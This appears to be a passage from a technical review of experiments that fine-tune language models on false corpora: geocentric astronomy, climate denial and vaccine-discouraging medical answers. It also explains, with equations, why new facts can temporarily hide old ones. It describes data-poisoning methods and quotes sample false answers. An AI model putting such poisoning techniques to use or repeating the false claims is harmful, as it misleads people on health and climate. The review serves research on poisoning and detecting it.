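$$P(\text{geo}) = \sum_{f} P(f)\,P(\text{geo} \mid f)$$

Here $f$ is either "premodern" or "not premodern". Outputs outside the premodern frame were almost never geocentric, so the premodern term accounts for nearly all of the sum. That term is $0.309 \times 0.243$, or 7.5%, for the original model and $0.654 \times 0.235$, or 15.4%, after 1,000 steps. The measured totals were 8.2% and 15.9%.

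If only the premodern share had changed, geocentric outputs would have risen to $0.654 \times 0.243$, or 15.9%. If only the geocentric rate had changed, they would have fallen slightly, to $0.309 \times 0.235$, or 7.3%. The whole rise in geocentric outputs therefore comes from the larger premodern share.

This average could hide a change, because training brought many new outputs into the premodern frame and these may differ from the ones already there. The results for each type of prompt make that less likely. The geocentric share divided by the premodern share fell from 35% to 31% for astronomy prompts and from 34% to 27% for declarative ones, and rose only from 15% to 16% for questions.

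Training also made the accurate, heliocentric claim much rarer within the premodern frame. If 12.7% of premodern outputs had remained heliocentric, these alone would have made up $0.654 \times 0.127$, or 8.3%, of all outputs after 1,000 steps. The actual total, including heliocentric outputs in the modern frame, was 2.7%. De Bernardis reports this drop and notes that ambiguous text mostly replaced the heliocentric outputs. His broader statement that stance within each frame stayed stable is true of the geocentric rate but not of the heliocentric rate.

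The stable 66.7% in the last row of the table is based on very few outputs. Only about 15 outputs were heliocentric after 1,000 steps, so at most about 22 can have used the modern frame, compared with at least 141 from the original model. Orbital explanations had almost disappeared for these prompts, and too few were left to show whether training had changed them.

### What the labels can't settle

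The premodern label depends on concepts that geocentric astronomers invented, so it overlaps by design with the geocentric label. De Bernardis argues that if this overlap explained his result, the stance would have switched about as often as the frame. He compared the original model's outputs with those of the 1,000-step version, prompt by prompt. The frame went from modern to premodern in 25.2% of pairs, while the stance went from heliocentric to geocentric in only 3.4%.

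De Bernardis also repeated the labelling with stricter definitions. The premodern share rose from about 23% to 56%, while the geocentric rate within it stayed almost the same, at 32% and 33%. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one choice of wording, but a language model still did all the judging, and he reports no comparison with human labels. The judging model labelled one output from the original model geocentric, although the text merely attributes the idea of revolving heavens to common people who know of it only by hearsay.

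The geocentric rate might also stay near a quarter for a simpler reason. A 150-token passage on why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards can describe epicycles without mentioning the Earth's place. The rate may therefore measure how often such passages mention it at all. An ambiguous label means that the passage contained no clear position, not that the model is undecided between two answers.

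The p-values for the second phase are also too small, because the test treats all 560 pairs as independent although each prompt supplied five. This hardly matters for a change as large as the shift of frame. But only 19 pairs went from heliocentric to geocentric (two went the other way), and a few prompts could have produced most of them.

The prompts are a more serious problem. De Bernardis wrote them in a scholastic style, with phrases like "the wandering stars", because the small model had learned from old books. He then reused them for Qwen, and even the original Qwen model continued some of them with celestial spheres. Training may mainly have taught the model that sentences in this style come from old astronomy books, in which case it might still answer a plainly worded modern question correctly, but he didn't ask it one. The general prompts can't test this either, since they drew almost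 no cosmological claims from any version.

The experiment also lacks a matched truthful control. A good one would be the same model trained on heliocentric works in equally old prose, such as a translation of Copernicus. If heliocentric outputs became just as rare, the style would be responsible rather than the false astronomy. De Bernardis didn't examine the model's hidden states, so the results can't show whether the modern account was still available inside it. He warns against concluding that the model believed in geocentrism.

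### Climate denial in short answers

In an earlier experiment, Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) used a very different kind of contrary text. For *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, they collected claims about climate change from two existing datasets, sorted them into true and false, and had GPT-4-Turbo write a question for each one. They sometimes had to replace the questions by hand because GPT-4-Turbo tended to hint at whether the claim was true. For a claim that the climate crisis was manufactured for money, its question asked about a "conspiracy theory".

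The researchers trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on the false pairs by updating all its weights, and Llama 3 (8 billion) with LoRA to save computation. They kept a fifth of the pairs for testing. GPT-4-Turbo then judged whether each model's answer matched the content of the dataset's claim, contradicted it, or differed without contradicting it.

| Share of answers | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
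|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the true claim | 59.7% | 31.4% | 65.1% | 33.7% |
| Contradict the true claim | 6.4% | 41.6% | 11.7% | 29.8% |
| Match the false claim | 10.8% | 37.8% | 14.2% | 24.3% |
| Contradict the false claim | 63.5% | 46.6% | 65.5% | 54.1% |

Llama 2 became more than six times as likely to contradict a true claim. But on the questions written for false claims, both models still contradicted the claim more often than they repeated it.

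The trained models also wrote much less. Llama 2's answers to the questions about true claims shrank from 159 tokens to 20 on average. This change in length doesn't explain the result. A short answer has less room to include the expected fact, but it also has less room for contradictions, which became far more common. When Fore and colleagues later trained the poisoned model on true claims, its answers stayed short, at 22 tokens, but 59.2% of them matched the true claim, about the same share as at the start.

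Some of the false answers were hostile and barely addressed the question. When asked whether human activities cause climate change, Llama 2 replied that global warming is a hoax. Others were calm and relevant, such as an answer that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993, when the true figure is about 10 centimetres. The researchers consider the calm answers more dangerous because users are less likely to notice the error.

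The model's climate answers are too inconsistent to form a rival theory. In different answers, it claims that global warming is a hoax, that the human contribution to it is tiny, and that it has ended. Its answer about sea levels even accepts that the ice caps are melting. A general attitude of denial carried over to new questions more than a specific theory did. This is almost the reverse of the astronomy result, in which the model used the old theory's mechanisms but seldom asserted its main claim. The training texts probably explain the difference. Nearly every climate item was a short answer that took a side, while a treatise on planetary motion can go on for pages without restating that the Earth stands still.

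### Damage to other subjects, and signs of survival

Fore and colleagues also asked their models general knowledge questions unrelated to climate. Llama 3's share of matching answers rose by 3.4 percentage points, but Llama 2's fell by 6.8 points and its contradictions rose by 6. Their conclusion that the models lost essentially no factual content therefore holds for Llama 3 but not for Llama 2. AlignScore, an automatic scoring model, showed a much larger decline, but it was mostly spurious. For example, AlignScore gave the original model's long answer about the Eiffel Tower 0.85 out of 1 and the poisoned model's short, correct answer 0.01.

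The researchers infer from these results that language models represent different subjects independently. Their test is too easy to support that conclusion, because questions about capitals and rivers have little to do with climate science. If false claims spread to related facts, errors should appear first in subjects like atmospheric chemistry or the history of ice ages.

Fore and colleagues also tried to undo the poisoning. Training the model to make the false answers less likely (*gradient ascent*) further reduced the share of answers that matched the true claim, from 31.4% to 24.2%. *Gradient difference*, which combines this with ordinary training on examples that the model should retain, raised the share to 41.1% and cut contradictions of the true claim from 41.6% to 11.2%. They suggest that the model could revert to what it had learned before the poisoning. This is plausible, but the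 failure of gradient ascent is evidence against it, and if the examples to retain included true climate claims, the model may have learned the answers from those examples instead.

Their repairs also bear on De Bernardis's use of low-rank training (LoRA). When they trained the poisoned Llama 2 on true claims with LoRA, 50.8% of its answers matched the true claim, compared with 59.2% when they updated all the weights. The two runs used different learning rates, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a small change under LoRA is poor evidence that updating all the weights would also change a model's stance only slightly.

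### Later experiments on climate opinion and vaccines

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, used climate denial written by real people as training data. They took about 30,000 messages about climate change from the messaging service Telegram and had a GPT model grade each one from −2 to +2 by how far it agreed that climate change is an important issue to address. They then trained five LoRA versions of the Mixtral model, each on the 725 messages closest to one grade.

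Pairs of models debated the statement for five rounds, and the researchers estimated the opinion toward which each model tended to drift. This estimate varied with the training messages, and among the models compared, it was negative only for the version trained on strong disagreement. But each model began its debates with a written monologue for the opinion it was supposed to hold, and even the ordinary Mixtral drifted somewhat toward whatever opinion its monologue gave. The statement is also partly a value judgement, so a model could reject it without changing its account of how the climate works.

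There seems to be no comparable experiment on evolution denial. Some of the best-known work on vaccine misinformation concerns a model's first training. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports that replacing 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. For vaccine misinformation, this took about 2,000 articles and raised harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. These models were trained on the true and false claims together, so they had no settled knowledge for the falsehoods to overwrite.

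In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models on answers that discouraged vaccination in response to real patient notes. They trained controls on ordinary answers to such notes. The table gives the share of test notes for which each model recommended a vaccine.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary answers | Discouraging answers |
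|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.0% | 86.6% | 2.5% |

The last row shows why the controls matter. The poisoned version had lost nearly all its vaccine recommendations compared with the control, but hardly differed from the original Llama 2, which almost never recommended a vaccine.

GPT-4o scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on three medical exams after the vaccine poisoning than after ordinary training, although Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned and control models as about equally good. On one exam the score was 69.9% after poisoning and 73.6% after ordinary training, a gap clearly larger than the margin of error. Still, most of the model's medical knowledge must have survived. The experiment can't show whether its knowledge about vaccines survived, because the researchers counted its recommendations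 and didn't ask it whether vaccines work.

Yang and colleagues also compared the low-rank additions in versions of Llama 3.3 trained on different shares of poisoned answers, including ones recommending harmful drugs and needless tests. The larger the share of poisoned answers, the larger the additions' biggest weights were. They hope to use this to detect tampering. But training on any unfamiliar advice, true or false, might enlarge the weights in the same way. The ordinary answers were close to what the model would have written anyway, so learning them required little change.

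## Why learning new claims can hide old ones

A model can stop giving a correct answer after training on text that never mentions the subject. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned models on new facts alone, and recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly returned. The old facts never reappeared in the training text, so the weights must have held them all along. None of the new facts contradicted an old one, so the experiments are only limited evidence about training on text that contradicts what a model has learned. But the researchers' explanation is precise enough to derive a prediction for that case.

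### Facts that disappeared and came back

The researchers generated biographies of fictitious people, the kind of data in which Zheng and colleagues had identified spurious forgetting in 2025. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. Answers for the 2,000 people in set A came from the first half, and answers for the 2,000 in set B came from the second. They trained a small *transformer*, the type of network used in current language models, on both sets until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

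When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they all came from the second half, recall of B barely changed at first. But recall of A fell to 12% while the model could still recall fewer than half of the new facts (*collapse*), rose again as the model learned the rest (*recovery*), and then declined slowly (*erosion*). After 1,200 steps, recall of A was 29%.

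Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the model still ranked the correct answer first among answers from the same half for 86% of A's facts. For someone born in Boston, it might name a city from the other half but still rank Boston above every other city in its own half. The model's errors on the old facts came mostly from favoring the new group of answers, and seldom from confusing the old answers with one another.

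### Keys that share a component

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller model, an associative memory in which each fact has the key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector of length one that all facts share, and $e_i$ is a random vector of length one that belongs to fact $i$ alone. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part roughly corresponds to the wording of a question about hometowns, and the specific part to the person's name. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different keys is close to $\alpha$.

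The memory has two weight matrices with a normalization step between them:

$$h_i = W_1 k_i, \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\right)$$

The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state with $d$ entries. Normalization rescales that state to a fixed length, and the second matrix turns the result into one logit per possible answer. Transformers also contain normalization layers, and the model that the researchers trained on biographies has one just before its output layer.

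### Why the old facts move together

Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. Moving the state against $\delta_b$ makes the correct new answer more likely, so we can think of $\delta_b$ as the fact's error. Because $h_b = W_1 k_b$, training on $n$ new facts in very small steps changes the first matrix at the rate

$$\dot{W}_1 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \delta_b\, k_b^{\top}$$

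An old fact $a$ isn't in the training data, but its hidden state depends on the same matrix. Multiplying both sides by its key gives

$$\dot{h}_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

As in the simpler memory with one matrix, each new fact pushes the old state in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. That overlap is about $\alpha$ for every pair, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \delta_b$$

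The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. This movement is the *common shift*. The approximation leaves out small random overlaps between the fact-specific parts of the keys, which vary in sign and largely cancel. In simulations with $\alpha = 0.5$, the approximation matched the actual updates to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

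A shared movement hides old facts only if it favours other answers. At the start, the model's predictions for unfamiliar people are spread over both halves of the answers, but the correct new answers are all in the second half, so every error includes a push from the first half to the second. The correct answer within the second half differs from person to person, so that part of the errors averages out. When the researchers drew the new answers from both halves, the old states still moved together nearly as far, but the push toward one half was ten times weaker and recall of A declined only gradually.

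### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Suppose that Boston leads the best answer in the other half by 4 logits and the next-best answer in its own half by 3. If a shift adds 5 to every logit in the other half, Boston falls 1 logit behind the best answer there but keeps its lead of 3 in its own half. The model now answers wrongly, although the shift changed nothing that distinguishes this fact from other old facts. In the simulated memory, recall of A fell as low as 17% during the collapse, but at that point the correct answer still ranked first within its half for 93% of A's facts.

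Normalization deepens the collapse because it gives every state the same length, so the part that identifies an individual fact must shrink as the shared part grows. At the lowest point of the collapse, these parts had shrunk by about a third, and the average cosine similarity between old states (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) had risen from 0.06 to 0.54.

The same trade-off later reverses the shift. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the individual part of a new fact's state. If these lengths are the same for all new facts, then approximately

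$$\dot{s} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The *shared margin*, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$, measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The *individual margin*, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$, measures the same for the individual parts of the states. Both are averages over the new facts.

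Early on, the shared margin is positive because the shift points to the correct half. The individual margin is negative because the individual parts confidently point to wrong answers. Both terms then make $s$ grow. A larger shift moves the predictions into the correct half and also shrinks the misleading individual parts.

The shared margin soon falls to about zero, because one shared direction can select the half but not the answer within it. The model takes longer to learn the individual answers because each fact's own error reaches its state with a weight of only $1/n$, while the common error has a weight of $\alpha$. Once the model has learned them, the individual margin turns positive. The shift then dilutes information that the new facts need, so further training on those facts reduces the shift. The old states carry the same shift, so reducing it makes their facts readable again.

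Without normalization, a growing shared part would not shrink the individual parts. The equation then reduces to $\dot{s} = \alpha\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift, and in simulations of this case the old facts never recovered.

Recovery is still incomplete. The force that undoes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear. The second matrix also acquires a bias toward the new answers, and nothing reverses it. When the researchers froze that matrix during fine-tuning, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

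Erosion has a different cause, the small random overlaps that the approximation left out. Subtracting the average movement of the old states from the movement of fact $a$ gives its *fact-specific drift*:

$$\dot{\varepsilon}_a = -\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{n}\sum_b k_b\cdot(e_a-\bar{e})\,\delta_b$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the old facts' specific parts. The equation has no term that depends on $\varepsilon_a$ and could pull it back to zero, so the drift accumulates for as long as the new facts produce errors. It also makes particular mistakes more likely. When the simulated memory got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact.

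The researchers separated the two processes by deleting the shared part of the change to $W_1$. When recall was lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to 91%, and the missing 9% had eroded. Blocking the shared direction at every training step prevented the collapse but did not help in the long run. After 5,000 steps, recall was 45%, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

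### Tests in the biography transformer

A real transformer might forget for other reasons, so Palit and colleagues also tested the explanation in one. For every old fact, they measured how much each logit had changed since the start of fine-tuning. They then averaged these changes over all of A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

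This is good evidence that the facts had survived. The correction is the same for everyone in A, and a single set of adjustments for birthplaces can't contain 2,000 people's birthplaces, so the correction can't have supplied the answers. Keeping only the average change also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than the real one. The common shift brought many facts close to failing, and their individual drift then made them fail.

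The timing of the collapse also fits this explanation. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the collapse reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, the lowest point came when the model had learned 89% of the new facts, so the 36% to 44% range isn't a universal threshold. In the simulated memory, the shift peaked when the individual margin turned positive, regardless of the number of new facts.

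The first transformer lacked the feed-forward layers that ordinary language models have. A second one that included them forgot less. Its recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, then declined to 75%. Subtracting the average change raised the lowest recall to 99%.

### A pretrained language model

The biographies were designed to meet the conditions for a collapse. OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, learned its facts from ordinary text, so its keys might not share enough structure for a collapse. The researchers tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, a standard collection, and the model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning.

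They then trained it either on new facts about invented people, who were randomly assigned real employers, cities, countries and languages, or on new facts about little-known real products and their manufacturers. No new answer in either set started with the same token as a tracked old answer. An invented name doesn't help predict where the person works, but the type of product offers some clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. With products, a shared direction can therefore keep helping the model choose among manufacturers, and the shift should never reverse.

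Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, whether the training documents were about invented people or real products. For most of the facts it initially got wrong, the model already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but it ranked some other text that didn't answer the question even higher. The training documents taught it to give an answer. Recall then fell, and it partially recovered only with the documents about invented people.

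| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

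The rows for invented people come from the smaller of two training sets, which had 250 people. The pattern matches the prediction, but the recovery doesn't mean that the random facts were safer. Only the run on people included a recovery, yet at step 400 the model recalled 38% of the old facts in that run and 55% in the run on products.

The columns on removed directions show the results of a test on the weights. The *singular value decomposition* splits the change in a weight matrix into pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, and sorts them by size. In the small memory, every new fact adds to the common shift through the shared key direction $\mu$, so the largest piece should contain the shift while it is growing. The researchers subtracted the largest piece from the changes to 112 matrices in OLMo. This piece accounted for only about 15% of the squared size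 of a typical change, but removing it raised recall at the lowest point of the collapse from 28% to 77%. Subtracting a random piece of the same size had no effect.

Removing a random direction is a weak test, because such a direction is nearly at right angles to most of the hidden states that a matrix receives, and removing it would do little whatever had caused the forgetting. A more serious concern is that the edit may simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training, since removing the largest piece also removed some of the new learning. The researchers checked this by comparing edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new product facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both recalled 66%, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and the unedited model 72%. The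 edit therefore did more than rewind training, but late in training its advantage was much smaller than it appears from the table alone.

Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways besides predictability.

### When the new claim contradicts the old one

In all these experiments, the old and new facts could be true together. For example, an invented person's employer doesn't conflict with anything the model knew. A corpus that contradicts what the model learned earlier instead attaches a new answer to an old key. The researchers didn't test that case, so what follows extrapolates from their equation.

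Suppose a corpus contains $n$ false claims, each about a different fact that the model knows, and each claim has exactly the same key as the fact it contradicts. The overlap between fact $a$ and its own false version is then 1, while its overlap with every other claim is still about $\alpha$. The equation for the old hidden state becomes

$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\delta_a - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{b\neq a}\delta_b$$

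With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the claim that contradicts the fact has a weight of 0.001. Each of the other 999 claims has a weight of 0.0005, for a total of 0.4995. If all the errors had the same size and direction, the other claims would together push the state about 500 times as hard as the direct contradiction. Early in training, a true answer might therefore disappear mainly because of false statements about *other* facts. The ratio is lower for a smaller corpus, and would be about 25 for the 52 facts that Churina and colleagues used.

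If the errors have unrelated directions, most of this push cancels out. The sum of 999 unrelated vectors of equal length is only about 32 times as long as one of them, which gives a combined push of 0.016. That is still 16 times the direct push, but its direction is arbitrary, so it doesn't consistently favour any group of wrong answers.

Contradiction matters most in the later phases. In this memory, one key produces one hidden state and one answer. To fit the false claim, the individual part of that state must eventually favour the false answer, so the false answer is the one that appears when the common shift shrinks. True facts that the corpus never contradicts could still return. The equation thus predicts that training hides neighbouring facts temporarily and, if it lasts long enough, replaces the contradicted ones. Removing the shift should recover a contradicted fact only early in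 training.

Fine-tuning may leave a trace of the true answer even after a false one replaces it. Training almost stops changing the model's internal state once the false answer has nearly all the probability. This requires the false answer to score far above the true one, but the true one can still score above some unrelated answers.

The simulations also differ from a contrary corpus in how training changes the output weights. In the simulations, the output weights for A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse, because the model soon stopped assigning probability to these answers when it saw a new fact. In a contrary corpus, the model initially predicts the true answer, so training also lowers that answer's probability through the output weights. Removing a shift from the hidden states wouldn't undo that damage.

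Real models can also have different keys for different wordings of the same question. Training on a false claim could then replace the answer for the trained wording but leave the true answer intact for another wording. Churina and colleagues' result in Russian might be an intermediate case, where the keys for the Russian questions overlapped with the English keys enough for the model to lose the true answers but not enough for it to learn the false ones.

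*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of teaching models compatible and contradictory facts. The researchers taught three older models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B) 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts were compatible with what the models knew, most of the original knowledge survived. Contradictory facts severely damaged it, including knowledge unrelated to the contradictions.

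With all weights trainable, the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictory facts, so longer training might have caused some of the damage. But the damage also appeared with LoRA, where the training settings were the same for both kinds of facts and the models learned the contradictory ones less well. This fits the idea that claims that contradict a confident prediction start with larger errors and so cause larger changes to everything that shares their keys. Clemente and colleagues describe the old knowledge as destroyed, but lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the facts were erased or hidden.

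### When false answers have enough in common

Whether a corpus produces a harmful shared push depends mostly on how much the model's average prediction for the claims differs from the average answer in the corpus. Suppose a model gives the correct birthplaces for 1,000 people, all born in Europe. One corpus replaces every birthplace with an Asian city. The model initially puts nearly all its probability on European cities, none of which is a training answer, so every error includes a push from Europe to Asia. Another corpus shuffles the original birthplaces among the same people. Its claims are just as false, but each city is the training answer exactly as often as it was the true answer, so on average there is almost no push toward any city. We should expect a collapse from the first corpus and a more gradual, fact-by-fact loss from the second.

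The contrary corpora in earlier experiments probably differ in how much their errors have in common. False capitals are cities, as true capitals are, so those errors may have little in common. The climate answers that Fore and colleagues used nearly all took the same side. De Bernardis's astronomy texts shared a vocabulary of spheres and epicycles, and most of the shift toward premodern explanations came early in training, as we would expect if a model first learns what its training texts share. But those texts also shared an old-fashioned style, and a shared style has the same effect in the equation as a shared falsehood. Wrong answers may also have falsity itself in common, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on them changed answers to unrelated questions too, and that this effect was larger when the training answers were more clearly wrong.

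The OLMo results suggest that shared content also affects whether the old facts return. The claims of a coherent false theory are partly predictable, like the makers of the real products, so the shared direction might remain useful, in which case training would not remove it. Unrelated errors are more like the facts about the invented people, and training on a list of them might allow facts outside the list to recover. These predictions are also extrapolations.

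### Forgetting grows with overlap

The equation also predicts more forgetting when the keys overlap more. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each of a set of made-up places belongs to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The relation, the question format and the countries stayed the same. The researchers then measured how far accuracy fell from its peak on facts that the model had reliably known and that weren't in the training data.

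With a million name-like places, accuracy fell by 39 percentage points. With identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, at any scale from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, so a shortage of storage space is an unlikely explanation. Two intermediate conditions, in which identifier fragments replaced one or two pieces of each name, gave intermediate results with 10,000 places:

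| New names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity is the average cosine between hidden states in the last layer, measured before fine-tuning, so the training can't have created it.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory much like that of Palit and colleagues, but without the normalization step. In theirs, the effect of new fact $j$ on a stored fact is a factor for its answer times the key overlap $\rho_j$. Across many new facts, these effects differ in sign and add up like a random walk, whose typical size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps:

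$$P(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S = \sum_j \rho_j^2$$

Here $m$ is the stored answer's initial lead over its strongest competitor, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a decreasing function. The model should first lose facts whose stored answers have a small lead. In a separate run on real but unfamiliar facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts the model had known reliably, and by about 21 points on facts it had answered correctly only under some prompts.

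The formula predicts which cases cause more forgetting, but not how much. The identifiers had a cosine similarity of 0.45 and caused almost no forgetting, so we can't use these cosines directly as $\alpha$. Hidden states in language models often share a large component whatever the text is about, so 0.45 may be close to the similarity between unrelated texts.

The two accounts seem to disagree about whether the choice of new answers matters. Palit and colleagues found that moving all the new answers into a separate group turned a slow decline into a collapse. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random codes, and the loss of old facts hardly changed. Whatever the answers were, the loss was 38 to 41 points when the places had name-like names and 4 points when they had identifiers. Their training data also included facts the model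 already knew, which may explain the difference. In the simulations by Palit and colleagues, mixing in some old facts prevented much of the collapse in the others but little of the slow decline.

Measurements of the hidden states support this reading. Kaplan and colleagues found that the states of the untrained facts had moved relative to one another, not just together. These changes were much smaller under self-distillation, a method that penalises changes in the model's outputs. Their experiment therefore seems to have captured mainly fact-specific drift, while the collapse in the biographies seems to have come mainly from the common shift.

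Questions about the capitals of France and Peru may have very similar keys, although the two names look nothing alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four models of 2 to 31 billion parameters on false facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then retested other facts that the models had answered correctly, up to five links away in a network of facts from Wikipedia. When the names in the false fact and the other fact closely resembled each other, the other answer became wrong 64% of the time. But such pairs made up less than 1% of the total, and when the names had little resemblance, the other answer still became wrong about 35% of the time.

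Facts with popular answers, which many other facts share, failed more often than facts with rare ones. This is compatible with firmly learned facts resisting longer, because a popular answer can belong to a fact that the model has learned only weakly. Changes to output weights may explain some of these failures. When training makes a model less likely to answer "Paris" for the capital of France, it may also make that answer less likely for other questions. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which inserting a single fact that conflicted with a model's knowledge changed even what the model made up in response to logically unrelated prompts.

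## Where in the network the false answer takes over

Churina and colleagues examined the internals of their poisoned Qwen2.5 models using the logit lens, a similarity index, attention-head removal, and activation patching. They conclude that repeated false claims displace the original association inside the model. In an appendix, however, they suggest that poisoning may only corrupt how the model finally selects an answer and leave the stored knowledge in place. Their measurements are compatible with both readings.

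When a model recalls a fact, its early and middle layers normally add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's token, which is "France" in "The capital of France is". Later layers use *attention*, which lets one token position read from earlier ones, to bring the relevant part to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) illustrates this movement with patching, replacing single hidden states in a sentence about an actor with those from the same sentence about a linguist. In early layers, the replacement changed the model's answer when made at the subject's token, and in late layers when made at the last token.

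### The logit lens at the last token

Churina and colleagues applied the lens to the last token of each question at each of the 3B model's 36 layers, and averaged the gap between the true and the false answer over all 52 questions. At the end of training, the average gap at layer 36 was −7.3 at a poison ratio of 1.0, −4.5 at 0.9 and −1.5 at 0.5. At 0.1 it was still positive, between +3 and +4.

Layer 36 is the last one, so these values are the model's output. Under full poisoning, the average stayed between about −0.6 and +0.4 up to layer 27, then fell sharply. The researchers call this late-layer collapse and found it at every ratio from 0.5 up.

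The average hides a lot of variety. On the question about the striped animal, the preference switched from zebra to okapi as early as layer 9. On the question about the fastest land animal, the poisoned model favoured the cheetah until layer 26, crossed zero near layer 28 and ended at −11.5. An early checkpoint ended at +4.5 on the same question, a difference of 16 logits. (The paper also gives 16 as the average change over all questions, but its own averages imply about 8.)

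Some of the evidence that the model still knew about the cheetah in its lower layers and lost the answer only at the top is spurious. The researchers interpret a gap of about +18 in favour of the cheetah at layer 0 as intact knowledge. But layer 0 comes before any attention, so the state at the last token contains only that token and nothing about the question. The gap can only reflect which of the two answers happens to resemble that token, which might be a question mark.

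The middle layers are also weak evidence, because the lens could barely detect the truth there to begin with. At step 100 of the fully poisoned run, the average gap in the middle layers never exceeded +0.54. By the end it had fallen to around −0.5. The standard deviation across the 52 questions was 3 to 6 logits, so the standard error of the average is about 0.4 to 0.8. Both averages are too close to zero to show whether the fact survived.

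Step 100 is also a poor baseline because the model had already trained on some false items by then. The original model would have been a cleaner comparison.

Poisoning could overwrite the facts without corrupting all layers uniformly, although the researchers argue otherwise. The answer normally reaches the last token only in the late layers, whether it is true or false. If training had completely replaced Paris with Marseille at the token "France", a lens at the last token would still not show Marseille until attention carried it there.

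### Similarity of hidden states

The second measurement compares the hidden states of clean and poisoned checkpoints using CKA, the similarity index introduced earlier. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the states of the two models, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The index runs from 0 to 1. Beneath the high overall value, Churina and colleagues found dips in the earliest layers and again in the last ones.

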